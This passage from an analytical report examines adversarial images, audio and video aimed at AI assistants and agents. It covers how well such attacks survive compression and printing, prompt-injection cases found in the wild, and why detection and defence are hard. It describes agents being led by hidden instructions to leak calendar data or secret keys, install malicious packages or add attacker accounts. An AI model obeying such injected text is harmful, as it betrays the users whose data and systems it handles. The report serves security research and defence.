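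A person in the room is another obstacle. Li, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) that earlier attacks relied on users ignoring both the strange sound and the assistant's sudden reply. Someone who hears a smart speaker announce that it is sending an email can try to stop it. This protection is weaker when an agent works silently, or when the user has given it a recording and left it to finish the task.

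Some inaudible attacks target the microphone instead of the model. Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio showed that signals hidden in an online video can reach a device's microphone through the device's own loudspeaker or a nearby one. These attacks depend on how microphones respond to sound, so a phone maker might stop them without changing any AI model. They are a separate problem from adversarial media, even though one video can contain both.

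### Video

Models that process video usually sample only some of its frames. A one-minute video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, and a model might sample 16 of them. If an attacker altered a single frame at random, the model would sample it less than 1% of the time, and even then the other 15 frames would show the real scene. An attacker therefore has to alter much of the video, which gives viewers more chances to notice flicker or noise.

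Models also differ in how they choose frames. *CAVALRY-V* (2025), a study of attacks on video models, explains that some take frames at regular intervals, others look for changes of scene, and others use a trained system to pick the important frames. A video altered to fool a model that uses one of these methods may not work on a model that uses another. The researchers tested their attack on open models and on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, without access to the models' internals.

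*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) reports that earlier attacks worked well on the model they were made for but poorly on others. Another difficulty it names is that the attacker doesn't know which frames the target model will sample. The paper's own attack needs no access to the target model. It creates the altered videos using a model built for still images, which suggests that image and video models share some weaknesses. However, the attack was meant to disrupt the target model's understanding of a video, which is easier than making it report a scene the attacker chose.

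Both studies date from 2025, before the large improvements in attacks on still images, so they may underestimate what an attacker could do now. Researchers have tested still-image attacks on ten or more recent commercial models and reported a success rate for each. Comparable measurements for video are hard to find, especially for attacks that replace the real scene with one the attacker chose.

Video sites also typically convert each upload into several versions at different resolutions, a process called transcoding. Compression saves space by storing many frames mainly as differences from their neighbours and discarding fine detail. This could blur a perturbation, or remove it from some versions and leave it in others, so two people who give their assistants the same link might be giving them different material. A convincing test would involve uploading altered videos, downloading every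 version and measuring the attack's success rate on each. Without such tests, success on an original video file is poor evidence that the attack works on the copies that circulate.

An attacker doesn't always have to overcome these obstacles. People often ask an assistant about a single frame or a thumbnail, and the evidence on still images applies more directly to those cases. If the model also processes the soundtrack, an attacker can alter that instead, and the attack won't depend on which frames the model selects.

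## Does the effect survive compression, screenshots and printing?

Websites, browsers and the assistant itself usually change an image's pixel values before the model receives it, which can disrupt a perturbation. In one detailed test, ordinary JPEG compression removed nearly all the effect of images that weren't designed to survive it, and about two thirds of the effect of those that were. That test simulated the compression, and hardly any published results involve an upload to a real platform. Processing can also help the attacker, because some images do harm only after software has shrunk or simplified them.

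### From upload to model

Suppose someone posts an altered photograph 3,000 pixels wide. The website typically shrinks it to a few standard sizes and compresses each one. A visitor's browser then loads one of those versions and scales it to fit the page. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) note in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that social media platforms and messaging services almost always compress pictures before storing or sending them.

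The version of the picture that the assistant receives depends on how it is shared. A visitor who saves and uploads the file gives the assistant the platform's version, while a screenshot taken by a visitor or agent shows the picture as displayed on that screen, along with whatever surrounds it. The assistant usually resizes the image again. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reports that AI products often shrink large images automatically before the model receives them.

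Taking a screenshot does little to weaken an adversarial image, because software can copy the pixels on the screen exactly. Any weakening comes from scaling the image beforehand or compressing the screenshot afterwards. The AgentHijack images, for instance, usually still made agents write the attacker's command after being displayed in a browser and captured in a screenshot, as long as their position on the page didn't change.

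The assistant's own resizing is also a limited obstacle. Misperception attacks on commercial models had average success rates of roughly 67% to 77% when the files were sent straight to the models. Those rates already include the effect of the companies' own resizing, but not of any changes a platform makes to a file beforehand.

### What JPEG compression discards

JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat tone through broad gradients to a fine checkerboard. Let c be the amount of one pattern in a block. To save space, the software divides c by a step size s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores only that number. When someone opens the file, the software restores the amount as

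c′ = s × round(c / s).

Fine patterns generally get larger rounding steps than broad ones, because people are less likely to miss fine detail. Lower quality settings make all the steps larger. Many small amounts of fine detail therefore round to zero and disappear.

A perturbation consists largely of such small amounts. Suppose the step is 20, so compression rounds each amount to the nearest multiple of 20, and a perturbation adds 8 units of a pattern to a block. If the block had none of that pattern, the 8 rounds to zero and the change vanishes. If the block already had 5 units, the total of 13 rounds up to 20. Without the perturbation, the 5 would have rounded to zero, so compression has enlarged the change from 8 to 20.

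Compression distorts a perturbation as well as weakening it. Rounding removes some of its many tiny changes and alters the size of others, so they no longer add up as the attacker planned.

### How much of the effect remains

Seip and Hein measured how well their attack survived image processing, using agents that chose among five garments in a mock shop. With the instructions used in this test, agents running four open models chose the garment with the altered picture 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 20.8% when its picture was unaltered. The last column of the table shows how much of that increase remained after each kind of processing. The averages and shares are calculated from the results for the four models.

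| Processing | Attacker's garment chosen | Share of the increase left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 100% |
| Darkened by 15 steps out of 255 | 84.6% | 96% |
| Light blur | 65.0% | 66% |
| Stronger blur | 25.2% | 7% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 28.0% | 11% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 22.6% | 3% |
| JPEG, quality 75, on images prepared for it | 41.3% | 31% |

Compression at quality 90 removed about nine tenths of the effect, even though most people would see no difference in a photograph at that high setting. Darkening the whole picture hardly reduced the effect, although it changed every pixel by nearly twice the perturbation budget of 8/255. Darkening leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels almost intact, whereas blur and compression destroy them.

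The last row shows the results when the researchers accounted for compression while making the images. On average, the attack recovered less than a third of what it had lost, though the researchers describe it as recovering much of the loss. The attacker's share of choices rose from 21.6% to 53.3% on Qwen3-VL, but only from 22.2% to 32.4% on GLM-4.6V. Even so, an attack still works if it gets the attacker chosen twice as often as chance.

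The researchers compressed these images at the quality setting they had prepared them for. A real platform might use another setting, resize the picture first or compress it twice, so 41.3% could be too high for an ordinary upload. A more determined attacker might exceed that figure, since this was a single experiment meant to show that compression is not a dependable defence.

Compressing a picture before it is attacked can make the attack more effective. Evans and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that had been compressed beforehand. On a standard set of small pictures, one simple attack cut a classifier's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed pictures and 8.5% on compressed ones. They attribute this to compression discarding information the classifier relies on, which leaves a smaller margin in favor of the correct label, so a smaller change to the picture can overturn it. The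 difference was smaller on another set, where accuracy fell to 18.7% and 13.1%, and a stronger attack reduced it to zero either way.

This result matters more where an attacker can change a picture after its last compression, such as on a website they run, than it does for public posts. Someone who posts a picture alters it before the platform compresses it, and that order tends to protect the viewer.

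### Tests on real platforms

Simulated compression is a poor substitute for a real upload, because platforms choose their own sizes and settings and can change them at any time. But for good ethical reasons, most studies of public websites, including the University of Utah's test of web agents, don't upload anything.

The exception is X, where Zhang and colleagues tested Grok. The images that fooled Grok, such as the photograph of a death cap, must have still worked after any processing X applied before Grok received them. So platform processing doesn't always stop an attack, even one with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

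However, these demonstrations can't show how many adversarial images X's processing would ruin. Measuring that would require comparing the same files before and after upload, on several platforms. The demonstrations may also be a poor guide to other sites, since a platform that runs its own assistant could give that assistant a better copy of the image than visitors see.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

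Some images become dangerous only when an assistant processes them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) demonstrated images that looked harmless at the full size the user saw but revealed written instructions when software scaled them down for the model.

The team made this work on several Google products, including Gemini's website, Google Assistant and Gemini CLI, the command-line version of Gemini, and on Genspark, another company's assistant. In one case, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware*, the attack sent a user's Google Calendar data to an outside email address without the user's approval. TechRadar traces the idea to a 2020 TU Braunschweig paper that identified image scaling as a weak point in machine learning systems.

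This is a prompt injection that uses ordinary words, and the model reads them correctly. The problem is that the person and the model are shown different things, so a company can fix it without changing the model.

The attack also depends on the picture being shrunk in a particular way. If a platform resized it first, the hidden text might be spoiled or become visible to everyone. The attack therefore suits files sent or offered for download at full size better than pictures in a social media feed.

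### Models that discard part of the picture

An image encoder divides a picture into patches and produces one embedding, or image token, for each. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 per image. Processing them all takes a lot of time and computation, so some systems keep only those that seem most important and discard or merge the rest. Two 2026 studies found images that a model interprets correctly with all the tokens but misinterprets when some are discarded or merged.

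Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, asked LLaVA-1.5 about each altered picture twice, once with all the image tokens and once with all but 32 to 192 of them discarded. They counted a failure as specific to discarding tokens only if the model had answered correctly both ways before the alteration and still answered correctly with all the tokens afterwards. Such failures occurred in 20.35% of cases on average. With all the tokens, the alteration made only 6.92% of previously correct answers wrong.

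The model failed more often when it kept fewer tokens. With one method of choosing tokens, its failure rate on questions about text in pictures rose from 11% when it kept 192 tokens to 32% when it kept 32 tokens.

To check the cause, Li and colleagues took failed cases and swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones. Swaps chosen with knowledge of the right answer corrected the model 42.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% for random swaps. The picture therefore often still contained the information the model needed, but the system had discarded it.

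*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. LLaVA kept 96.3% of its normal accuracy on the altered pictures when it used all its tokens. When the system discarded tokens, 22.1% of the answers that should have stayed correct became wrong.

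Discarding tokens also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In Yan and colleagues' tests, average accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.2% with all 576 tokens to about 58% with 16, and the attack lowered it further to about 42%. At such extreme settings, discarding tokens reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

In both studies' main tests, the attackers needed access to the image encoder but not to the language model or the method of discarding tokens. They could make the model give a wrong answer but could not choose which one. Both teams used open models and tested the altered files directly. A perturbation of 2/255 might not survive a platform's JPEG compression, so these images are a more plausible threat to a system that receives files unchanged. A company that tests only the full model and then releases a version that discards tokens to save computation would miss these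 failures.

### Printed pictures and signs

A printed picture goes through more changes. The printer can't reproduce every colour exactly, the light and viewing angle vary, and the camera adds noise and usually compresses the result. A perturbation can survive all this. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed printed adversarial images with a phone, and a classifier still mislabelled many of them. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles, and in 2018 Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a classifier mislabel a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The turtle's pattern and the stickers were clearly visible, though people wouldn't have known what they were for.

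Recent camera tests on multimodal models have mostly used readable instructions. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, placed printed text in view of a small driverless vehicle's camera, which sent pictures to a model that chose the vehicle's next move. The attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of trials, depending on which of six models was used. A trial counted as a success if the attacker's target word appeared in the model's reply. All six models were old by 2026.

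Success depended on whether the text was legible. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five, and from 93% on smooth floors to 30% on rough grass, where the moving camera blurred the picture. At an angle of 60 degrees the attack succeeded only 3% to 31% of the time, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to changes of viewpoint. At that angle, GPT-4o followed the text 12% of the time when a real camera took the picture, but had followed it 61% of the time in one simulator and 76% in another.

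Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested printed instructions by taking more than 200 indoor photographs with Meta's smart glasses. The instructions were meant to make a model, for example, send the wearer towards the wrong exit or describe a path with stairs as safe. Across 12 models, the attacks succeeded on average about 27% of the time at one metre and 13% at two and a half metres. Dim light and a 45-degree angle made less difference than distance.

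Both studies tested GPT-4o, which at one metre obeyed 93% of the time for the vehicle and 26% for the glasses. The tasks and scoring differed. Li and colleagues, for example, counted a wrong direction as a success only if the model didn't attribute it to the sign, which is a fairer measure of whether a user would be misled. Their results vary widely by task. They summarise real-world success as reaching 60%, but their breakdown shows 100% for the largest Qwen model on three tasks, including the stairs task. Each of those figures appears to rest on about 26 photographs.

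There is less evidence that optimised patterns still work when printed. *PhysPatch* (2025) shows a single patch making six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, report a stop sign in various driving scenes. These examples illustrate successes and don't give a success rate for photographs of printed patches.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, printed an optimised patch and put it in view of a real robot arm. The arm ran a model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The arm normally put a slice of bread in a basket, but it froze when the patch came into view, resumed when someone took the patch away and froze again when the patch returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freezing, since nothing else had changed, but it is one demonstration, and the paper gives no success rate for the real arm.

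The study reports an average success rate of 79.3% for "physical" patches made without access to the robot model's internals, but those tests took place in simulation. The patches are called physical because the team made them using a model trained on recordings of real robots. Any failed task also counts as a success for the attacker, and the simulated robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. The adversarial pattern itself therefore accounts for about 40 percentage points of the 79.3%.

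All these signs and patches were visible. None of the tests shows a modern assistant obeying or misreading a printed photograph because of changes that people would overlook.

### What happens to the odds along the way

A rough calculation shows how much a platform's processing could matter. Suppose a misperception image works on a commercial model 70% of the time when sent directly or posted on a platform that stores the file unchanged. If compression leaves 3% of the effect, as it did for Seip and Hein's unprepared images at quality 75, the posted copy works about 2% of the time. If it leaves 31%, as it did for the prepared ones, the copy works about 22% of the time. The calculation combines figures from two different kinds of attack, so it shows only the scale of the difference. The results are also averages over many files, and an attacker needs only a few that survive.

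A full-size, uncompressed screenshot doesn't change those odds. Scaling the picture before taking the screenshot lowers them, perhaps modestly if the scaling acts like a light blur and drastically if it acts like a stronger one. The assistant's own resizing doesn't lower them further in this example, because the 70% already accounts for it. If the model then discards image tokens, an image designed to exploit this is more likely to work, but there is no reason to expect the same of other images. Printing the picture and photographing it probably brings the odds close to zero for a change that people can't see, though a large, legible sign at close range has a fair chance of working on some models.

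Repeated copying should weaken an adversarial image further. Saving a JPEG again at the same settings changes little, because the stored values are already rounded. But each time someone crops or resizes the picture, or passes it through another app, the software divides it into new blocks and rounds again. The copies that people have edited and reposted most are therefore probably the least likely to work. Written instructions last longer, because they can work as long as a model can read the letters.

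## Has such media been found online, and can platforms detect it?

Attackers already hide written instructions for AI systems in emails and on web pages, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious use of an optimised image, sound or video against an assistant. This is limited reassurance, because the large searches published so far have been for text, and platforms would struggle to tell media with perturbations from ordinary uploads.

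### Hidden text in real attacks

In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment that would lead to malware or stolen login details. It also contained instructions hidden from the recipient. If the recipient overlooked the email, those instructions could make an assistant that summarises the inbox present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

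Barracuda's other real-world examples included an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false change of payment details to its summary, and a CV with instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate ten out of ten.

Other companies have found similar attempts. Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In December 2025, a website used 24 prompt injection techniques at once to get past AI systems that vet advertisements (*Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*). In October 2026, Forever Security found a text file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for AI coding agents to install a known malicious package. The firm says it stopped the agent before any code ran but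 couldn't work out how the file had got there (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

All of these attacks used text. They show that some attackers now write for AI systems as well as for people, but documenting an attempt is much easier than documenting that an assistant obeyed it.

### What the web scans counted

In April 2026 Google published a search for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model sort the matches, and then had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away from a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google thought most were experiments. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google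 didn't give the counts, so the growth may have started from a very small number.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 telltale phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own sites. Many of the injections in the wider collection, which included two more sources, were defensive, meant to protect a site's content or expose AI bots.

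The rest came from people using somebody else's site. 2,124 were in material that the site hosted for others, such as job postings, and only 220 were in comments and similar posts, which are the closest parallel to posting an adversarial picture where strangers will come across it. The figures are hard to interpret because Common Crawl leaves out most social media. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that their result is a "lower bound estimate".

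The injections rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Neither scan could have found an adversarial image, since both searched for phrases in text.

### Pictures in staged attacks

Two demonstrations that made the news in July 2026 did involve images, but researchers staged both of them, and both relied on written instructions.

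On 11 July the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published Ghostcommit, an attack that uses a PNG image (Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026)). The group put instructions in the image and submitted it to a software project along with ordinary-looking changes. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) points out that a human reviewer may read the code and skip the image. The image does nothing until a developer asks a coding agent for unrelated work. The agent then reads the image and copies the project's secret keys into the new code in disguised form.

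The security company DeepKeep called its version of visual prompt injection InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. An image in the project contained text that people would overlook, and the model added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. DeepKeep said two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models were susceptible. Its account gives no success rates, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

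These results are a reason to worry about readable text in pictures, but they aren't evidence that anyone has posted an optimised image to do harm.

### How much the silence is worth

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who had tested altered images on Grok's public account, were still writing about what platforms should do if such attacks "start appearing in the wild". Earlier lists of supposed real-world cases also need to be read with care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known examples, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some were tests in which academics attacked real products without malice, so it was unclear who would want to carry out the attack in earnest.

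A lack of reports is evidence of a lack of attacks only if somebody would have noticed them. Suppose attackers have posted N adversarial files, and each has a chance q of becoming publicly known as an attack. If the files are independent of each other, the chance of hearing nothing at all is

(1 − q)^N.

If each file has a 1% chance of being reported, there is a 37% chance that 100 files would all go unreported, but almost no chance that 1,000 would. If each file has a 0.01% chance, there is a 90% chance that even 1,000 files would all go unreported. The 1% and 0.01% reporting rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate.

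There are good reasons to think q is small. A false answer caused by a perturbation looks like any other mistake, and the person who receives it seldom has the unaltered picture for comparison. Hidden text is easier to expose, because anyone who inspects the email or the page's code can read it. This difference partly explains why hidden text has been reported and perturbations have not. Still, a campaign that fooled many users in the same way about a prominent picture would probably have attracted attention by now.

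### Why would an attacker bother?

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the lack of reports: attackers have easier ways to get what they want. In 2023 Apruzzese and colleagues summed this up as "real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient measures how a tiny change to each input number would shift the model's output, and optimisation uses it to choose a perturbation. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, after working with people in industry, could not identify a single attacker who had used gradients in a real attack.

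Attackers used much cruder methods instead. The team also released 100 phishing pages, made by criminals, that had got past a security company's AI-based detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists the tricks on these pages, notably a blurry logo on 23 of them. Nobody outside the company could confirm that the blur defeated the detector, but the pages had got through with no sign of optimisation.

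*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda found over a million phishing emails padded with extra text to confuse AI-based filters. NVIDIA questions how practical adversarial images are, because attackers rarely control every pixel of the picture a model receives.

Zhang and colleagues reply that attackers gain more from subtlety when they target assistants, because the victim sees both the picture and the assistant's answer about it. A sticker could therefore reveal the attack where a perturbation would not.

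The sceptics' case is also weaker for assistants in other ways. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons why gradient attacks are impractical against systems that watch networks for intruders: attackers can't see inside the model, test inputs on it, or freely alter network traffic. Attackers can't see inside a commercial assistant either, but images made on open models often work on it. Anyone with an account can test an assistant in private. Someone who posts a picture can change every pixel, so NVIDIA's objection applies much more to cameras and robots than to uploads.

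How useful a perturbation is depends on what the attacker wants. Hidden words are an easier way to make an agent run a command, and they have worked much better on commercial models. An attacker who wants an assistant to endorse a false picture may only need to post an ordinary fake, since assistants often accept those. Perturbations are more useful when the picture has to look right to people but the assistant has to make one particular mistake about it, such as calling a poisonous mushroom edible or a cheap watch expensive. That is a narrower set of crimes than the phrase "adversarial attack" suggests, but it includes fraudulent product listings, where a dishonest seller would make money from every success. Perturbations will also become more attractive by comparison if developers get better at blocking hidden text.

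### Matching known files

Platforms find much of the worst material they remove by comparing uploads with a list of previously identified files. They use two kinds of fingerprint for this comparison, and adversarial images cause problems for both.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Hashes can therefore distinguish an altered photograph from the original, but the altered copy's hash stops matching as soon as someone crops, resizes or compresses that copy.

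A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark in a picture, so it changes little when the picture is resized or compressed. Meta's openly published PDQ reduces each picture to 256 bits, and a platform treats two pictures as copies if only a small share of those bits differ. But a faint perturbation also barely changes this pattern, so the altered picture's hash will usually match that of the unaltered one. A platform that used such a hash to block the altered moon-landing photograph would probably block the genuine photograph too.

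A sensible procedure would be for the platform to use the perceptual hash to gather likely copies and then examine each one. It could ask a model about the copy and about a clean original, if it has one. This would also leave alone the copies whose perturbation has not survived re-encoding.

Some matching systems compare embeddings instead, which the perturbation is designed to change. This is probably why the altered pictures made by Zhang and colleagues misled the reverse image searches they tried. They report that even a screenshot of one altered picture misled a search. They also cite proof-of-concept attacks on perceptual hashing, so an attacker who targeted the fingerprint itself might defeat it too.

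Above all, matching can't find the first copy. Somebody has to recognise a file as adversarial before it can go on a list.

### Reports from users

Platforms also rely on users to report bad posts, but an adversarial image looks like an ordinary photograph, so users have no reason to report it. They can, however, notice an assistant's wrong answer. Someone who knows mushrooms may see Grok say a death cap is safe to eat and object. A few such complaints about one picture would be a strong clue that the picture is adversarial, particularly if the assistant kept making the same unlikely mistake.

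On X, the picture and the answer in such a complaint are both on the same service. Elsewhere they are usually on separate services. If a shopper saves a photograph from a marketplace and asks ChatGPT about it, OpenAI may learn of the error, but the marketplace hosts the file. Unless one company tells the other, neither knows both that the error occurred and where the file is hosted.

The complaint also has to fit a platform's rules, and platforms wrote their policies on manipulated media mainly to deal with fakes that mislead people about what happened. A photograph of a death cap mushroom altered to mislead an AI model still looks like a death cap to people. A moderator could reasonably conclude that it doesn't break such a policy, although a broader ban on fraud or dangerous advice might cover the post around it. A rule against media that mislead AI systems would have to define the offence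 by its effect on a model, and moderators would need a way to test for that effect.

### Detecting the perturbation itself

The classifiers that platforms use to find nudity or violence can't detect an adversarial image of this kind, because it contains nothing forbidden. Nie et al. and Zhang et al. also found that perturbed images can mislead moderation classifiers. A platform would need a different kind of detector that looks for signs of the perturbation.

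Researchers have tried to build a reliable detector for adversarial media for about a decade. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detection methods and found that an attacker who took the detector into account could evade all of them.

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi presented in 2018, illustrates how such detectors work. It simplifies a picture slightly and compares the model's output before and after. The model should still classify an ordinary photograph of a dog as a dog, whereas a perturbation may lose its effect, so a large difference between the two outputs is suspicious. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag roughly 5% of ordinary pictures. That rate was tolerable in a laboratory, but on a service with a billion uploads it would produce about 50 million false alarms.

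More recent evidence is mixed. Simple processing checks did poorly at detecting the AudioHijack recordings, while assistants in the Zurich study could pick out an altered portrait shown beside the original. But the portrait test can't measure a false-alarm rate, because the assistants had to choose one of the two pictures and couldn't call both clean.

Detectors still have some use, because an attacker who copies an old method without trying to hide it may leave visible noise that a detector could catch. But the history means that a detection rate measured on attackers who ignored the detector will overstate how well it works against attackers who take it into account.

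### A billion uploads

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when adversarial files are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform receives a billion uploads, of which 1,000 are adversarial. Its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary files. It would then flag 990 adversarial files and about a million ordinary ones. A real detector would probably do worse.

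| | Adversarial | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 | 1,000,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,011 |

The detector misses only ten adversarial files, but about 1,010 of every 1,011 files it flags are innocent. In general, if p is the share of uploads that are adversarial, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged files that are really adversarial is

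dp / (dp + a(1 − p)).

For half of the flagged files to be adversarial, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only ten more adversarial files.

The scans for hidden text had the same problem with real data. Google reported an "overwhelming number" of false positives, mostly articles and research papers about prompt injection. In the Common Crawl part of their study, Khodayari and colleagues got matches on 20,350 pages and confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The other 10,674, more than half, were false alarms, even though they made up only about nine in every million pages searched, far below the 0.1% in the example.

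Those researchers could settle most doubtful cases by reading the text around the match. A moderator checking a perturbed photograph has no such text, and would have to ask a model what the picture shows and compare the answer with their own impression. At 30 seconds a file, checking a million flagged files would take more than 8,000 hours.

Platforms could reduce the burden by checking fewer files. X, for example, could check only the pictures that people ask Grok about. If there were 50,000 of these a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 50 false alarms a week, which a small team could review. This would protect only Grok's users, since X doesn't know when somebody saves a picture and gives it to another company's assistant.

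The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the platform does next. Deleting a million innocent pictures to remove 990 bad ones would be unreasonable. Recompressing a flagged picture before showing it to an assistant would do little harm if the alarm was false, although it would not stop every attack.

### Pictures that artists alter for protection

Optimised images are common online because artists post them. Glaze, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, adds a perturbation to a picture of an artwork so that an AI model trained on it learns the wrong style. Artists have downloaded it millions of times. The same group's Nightshade, released in 2024, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns false associations, and a request for a dog might produce something more like a cat.

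Both programs are meant to affect models that train on the pictures, while the attacks in this report affect assistants that answer questions about pictures. A detector that checks only for perturbations may not be able to distinguish protected artworks from malicious files. If 100,000 of the billion uploads carried a protective perturbation and the detector recognised 99% of them, it would flag 99,000 artworks, a hundred times the number of malicious files it caught. The detector would be correct that these artworks contain a perturbation, but a platform that removed them would punish people for defending their work.

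Detection is easier when the tool that made the perturbation is known. In 2025 researchers at Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio reported that their program LightShed recognised images treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. A platform could use such a detector to set protected artworks aside. However, an error rate of 0.02% would misclassify 200,000 of every billion ordinary uploads, and attackers would be likely to abuse an exemption for anything that resembles protected art.

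A platform also can't tell from the pixels why someone altered a picture. It could instead judge files by their effect, and act only when a perturbation makes current assistants give a false and harmful answer. Under that rule, it would presumably leave most protected artworks alone, though a Nightshade picture might sometimes confuse an assistant even if the artist didn't intend it.

### What a provenance record proves

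Another approach is to record where a picture came from instead of searching it for signs of tampering. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a signed record to the file, stating, for example, which device took the picture and which edits followed. The record contains a cryptographic hash of the content. If someone later changes even one pixel without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches and software can show that the record is broken.

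A valid record therefore proves that the holder of a particular signing key vouched for the content and that nobody has changed it since. If the key belongs to a camera and the record lists no edits, that is good evidence that nobody added a perturbation afterwards on a computer. A news agency could use such records to show that its published photograph is the one its photographer took.

The record doesn't prove that a picture is harmless. Editing software can sign an altered file, and the signature will be valid because it correctly identifies what was signed. If the record mentions an edit, it doesn't show whether that edit was a perturbation or a colour adjustment unless the software describes the change accurately. A camera will also sign a photograph of a printed adversarial picture, although faint perturbations are unlikely to survive printing.

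A missing record is even weaker evidence, because most pictures online have none, including nearly all old ones, and many services strip them when they process an upload. Resizing or compression also changes the pixels, so a platform that wants to keep the chain of records unbroken has to add its own signed entry. As a hypothetical solution, Zhang and colleagues mention research on cryptographic checks that would tie an image to the camera that took it. Some of these designs can also verify that the image was later changed only in permitted ways.

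Provenance could be useful sooner where a platform can insist on it. A marketplace might require sellers to photograph products in its own app, which would sign each picture when it is taken. A picture altered afterwards would then fail the check. A social network can't reasonably demand the same of everyone who posts a photograph.

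## What can the makers of assistants do?

Developers can make altered images less effective and limit what an agent does when one fools it, but no known defence makes a model reliably perceive what people see. The changes that weaken attacks most also tend to make the assistant worse at ordinary tasks. Limiting an agent's actions can interfere less with those tasks, but it doesn't stop an assistant from giving a false answer.

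### Why there is no simple patch

A company that learns of an adversarial image can block that file and its close copies, but the model remains just as vulnerable to other files. In a colour picture 224 pixels square, a perturbation budget of 8/255 lets each of the 150,528 colour values take up to 17 levels, so the number of possible perturbations has about 185,000 digits. An attacker needs only one that misleads the model in a useful way, although hardly any of them would.

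Retraining the model to read one file correctly has the same drawback, and the new version can be more vulnerable than the old one. In 2026, researchers compared older commercial models with their successors and found that attacks worked better on the successor in two of six cases.

Published defences have a poor record. Zhang and colleagues recount that seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 had only made damaging perturbations harder to find, and that other researchers got past all seven. A later team broke all 13 defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Attempts to stop adversarial images made using public models from working on private ones have also achieved little.

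Even a defence that stopped 95% of attempts might not be enough, because attackers can test different pictures in private and post one that works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and 45 would give about a 90% chance.

Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, sorts defenses into three groups: developers can change how they train the model, adjust the model while it is in use, or leave the model unchanged and alter the image or its embedding. Training takes a lot of computation and may not protect against new kinds of attack. Adjusting a model in use slows each answer and makes the system more complicated.

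### Cleaning or randomising the input

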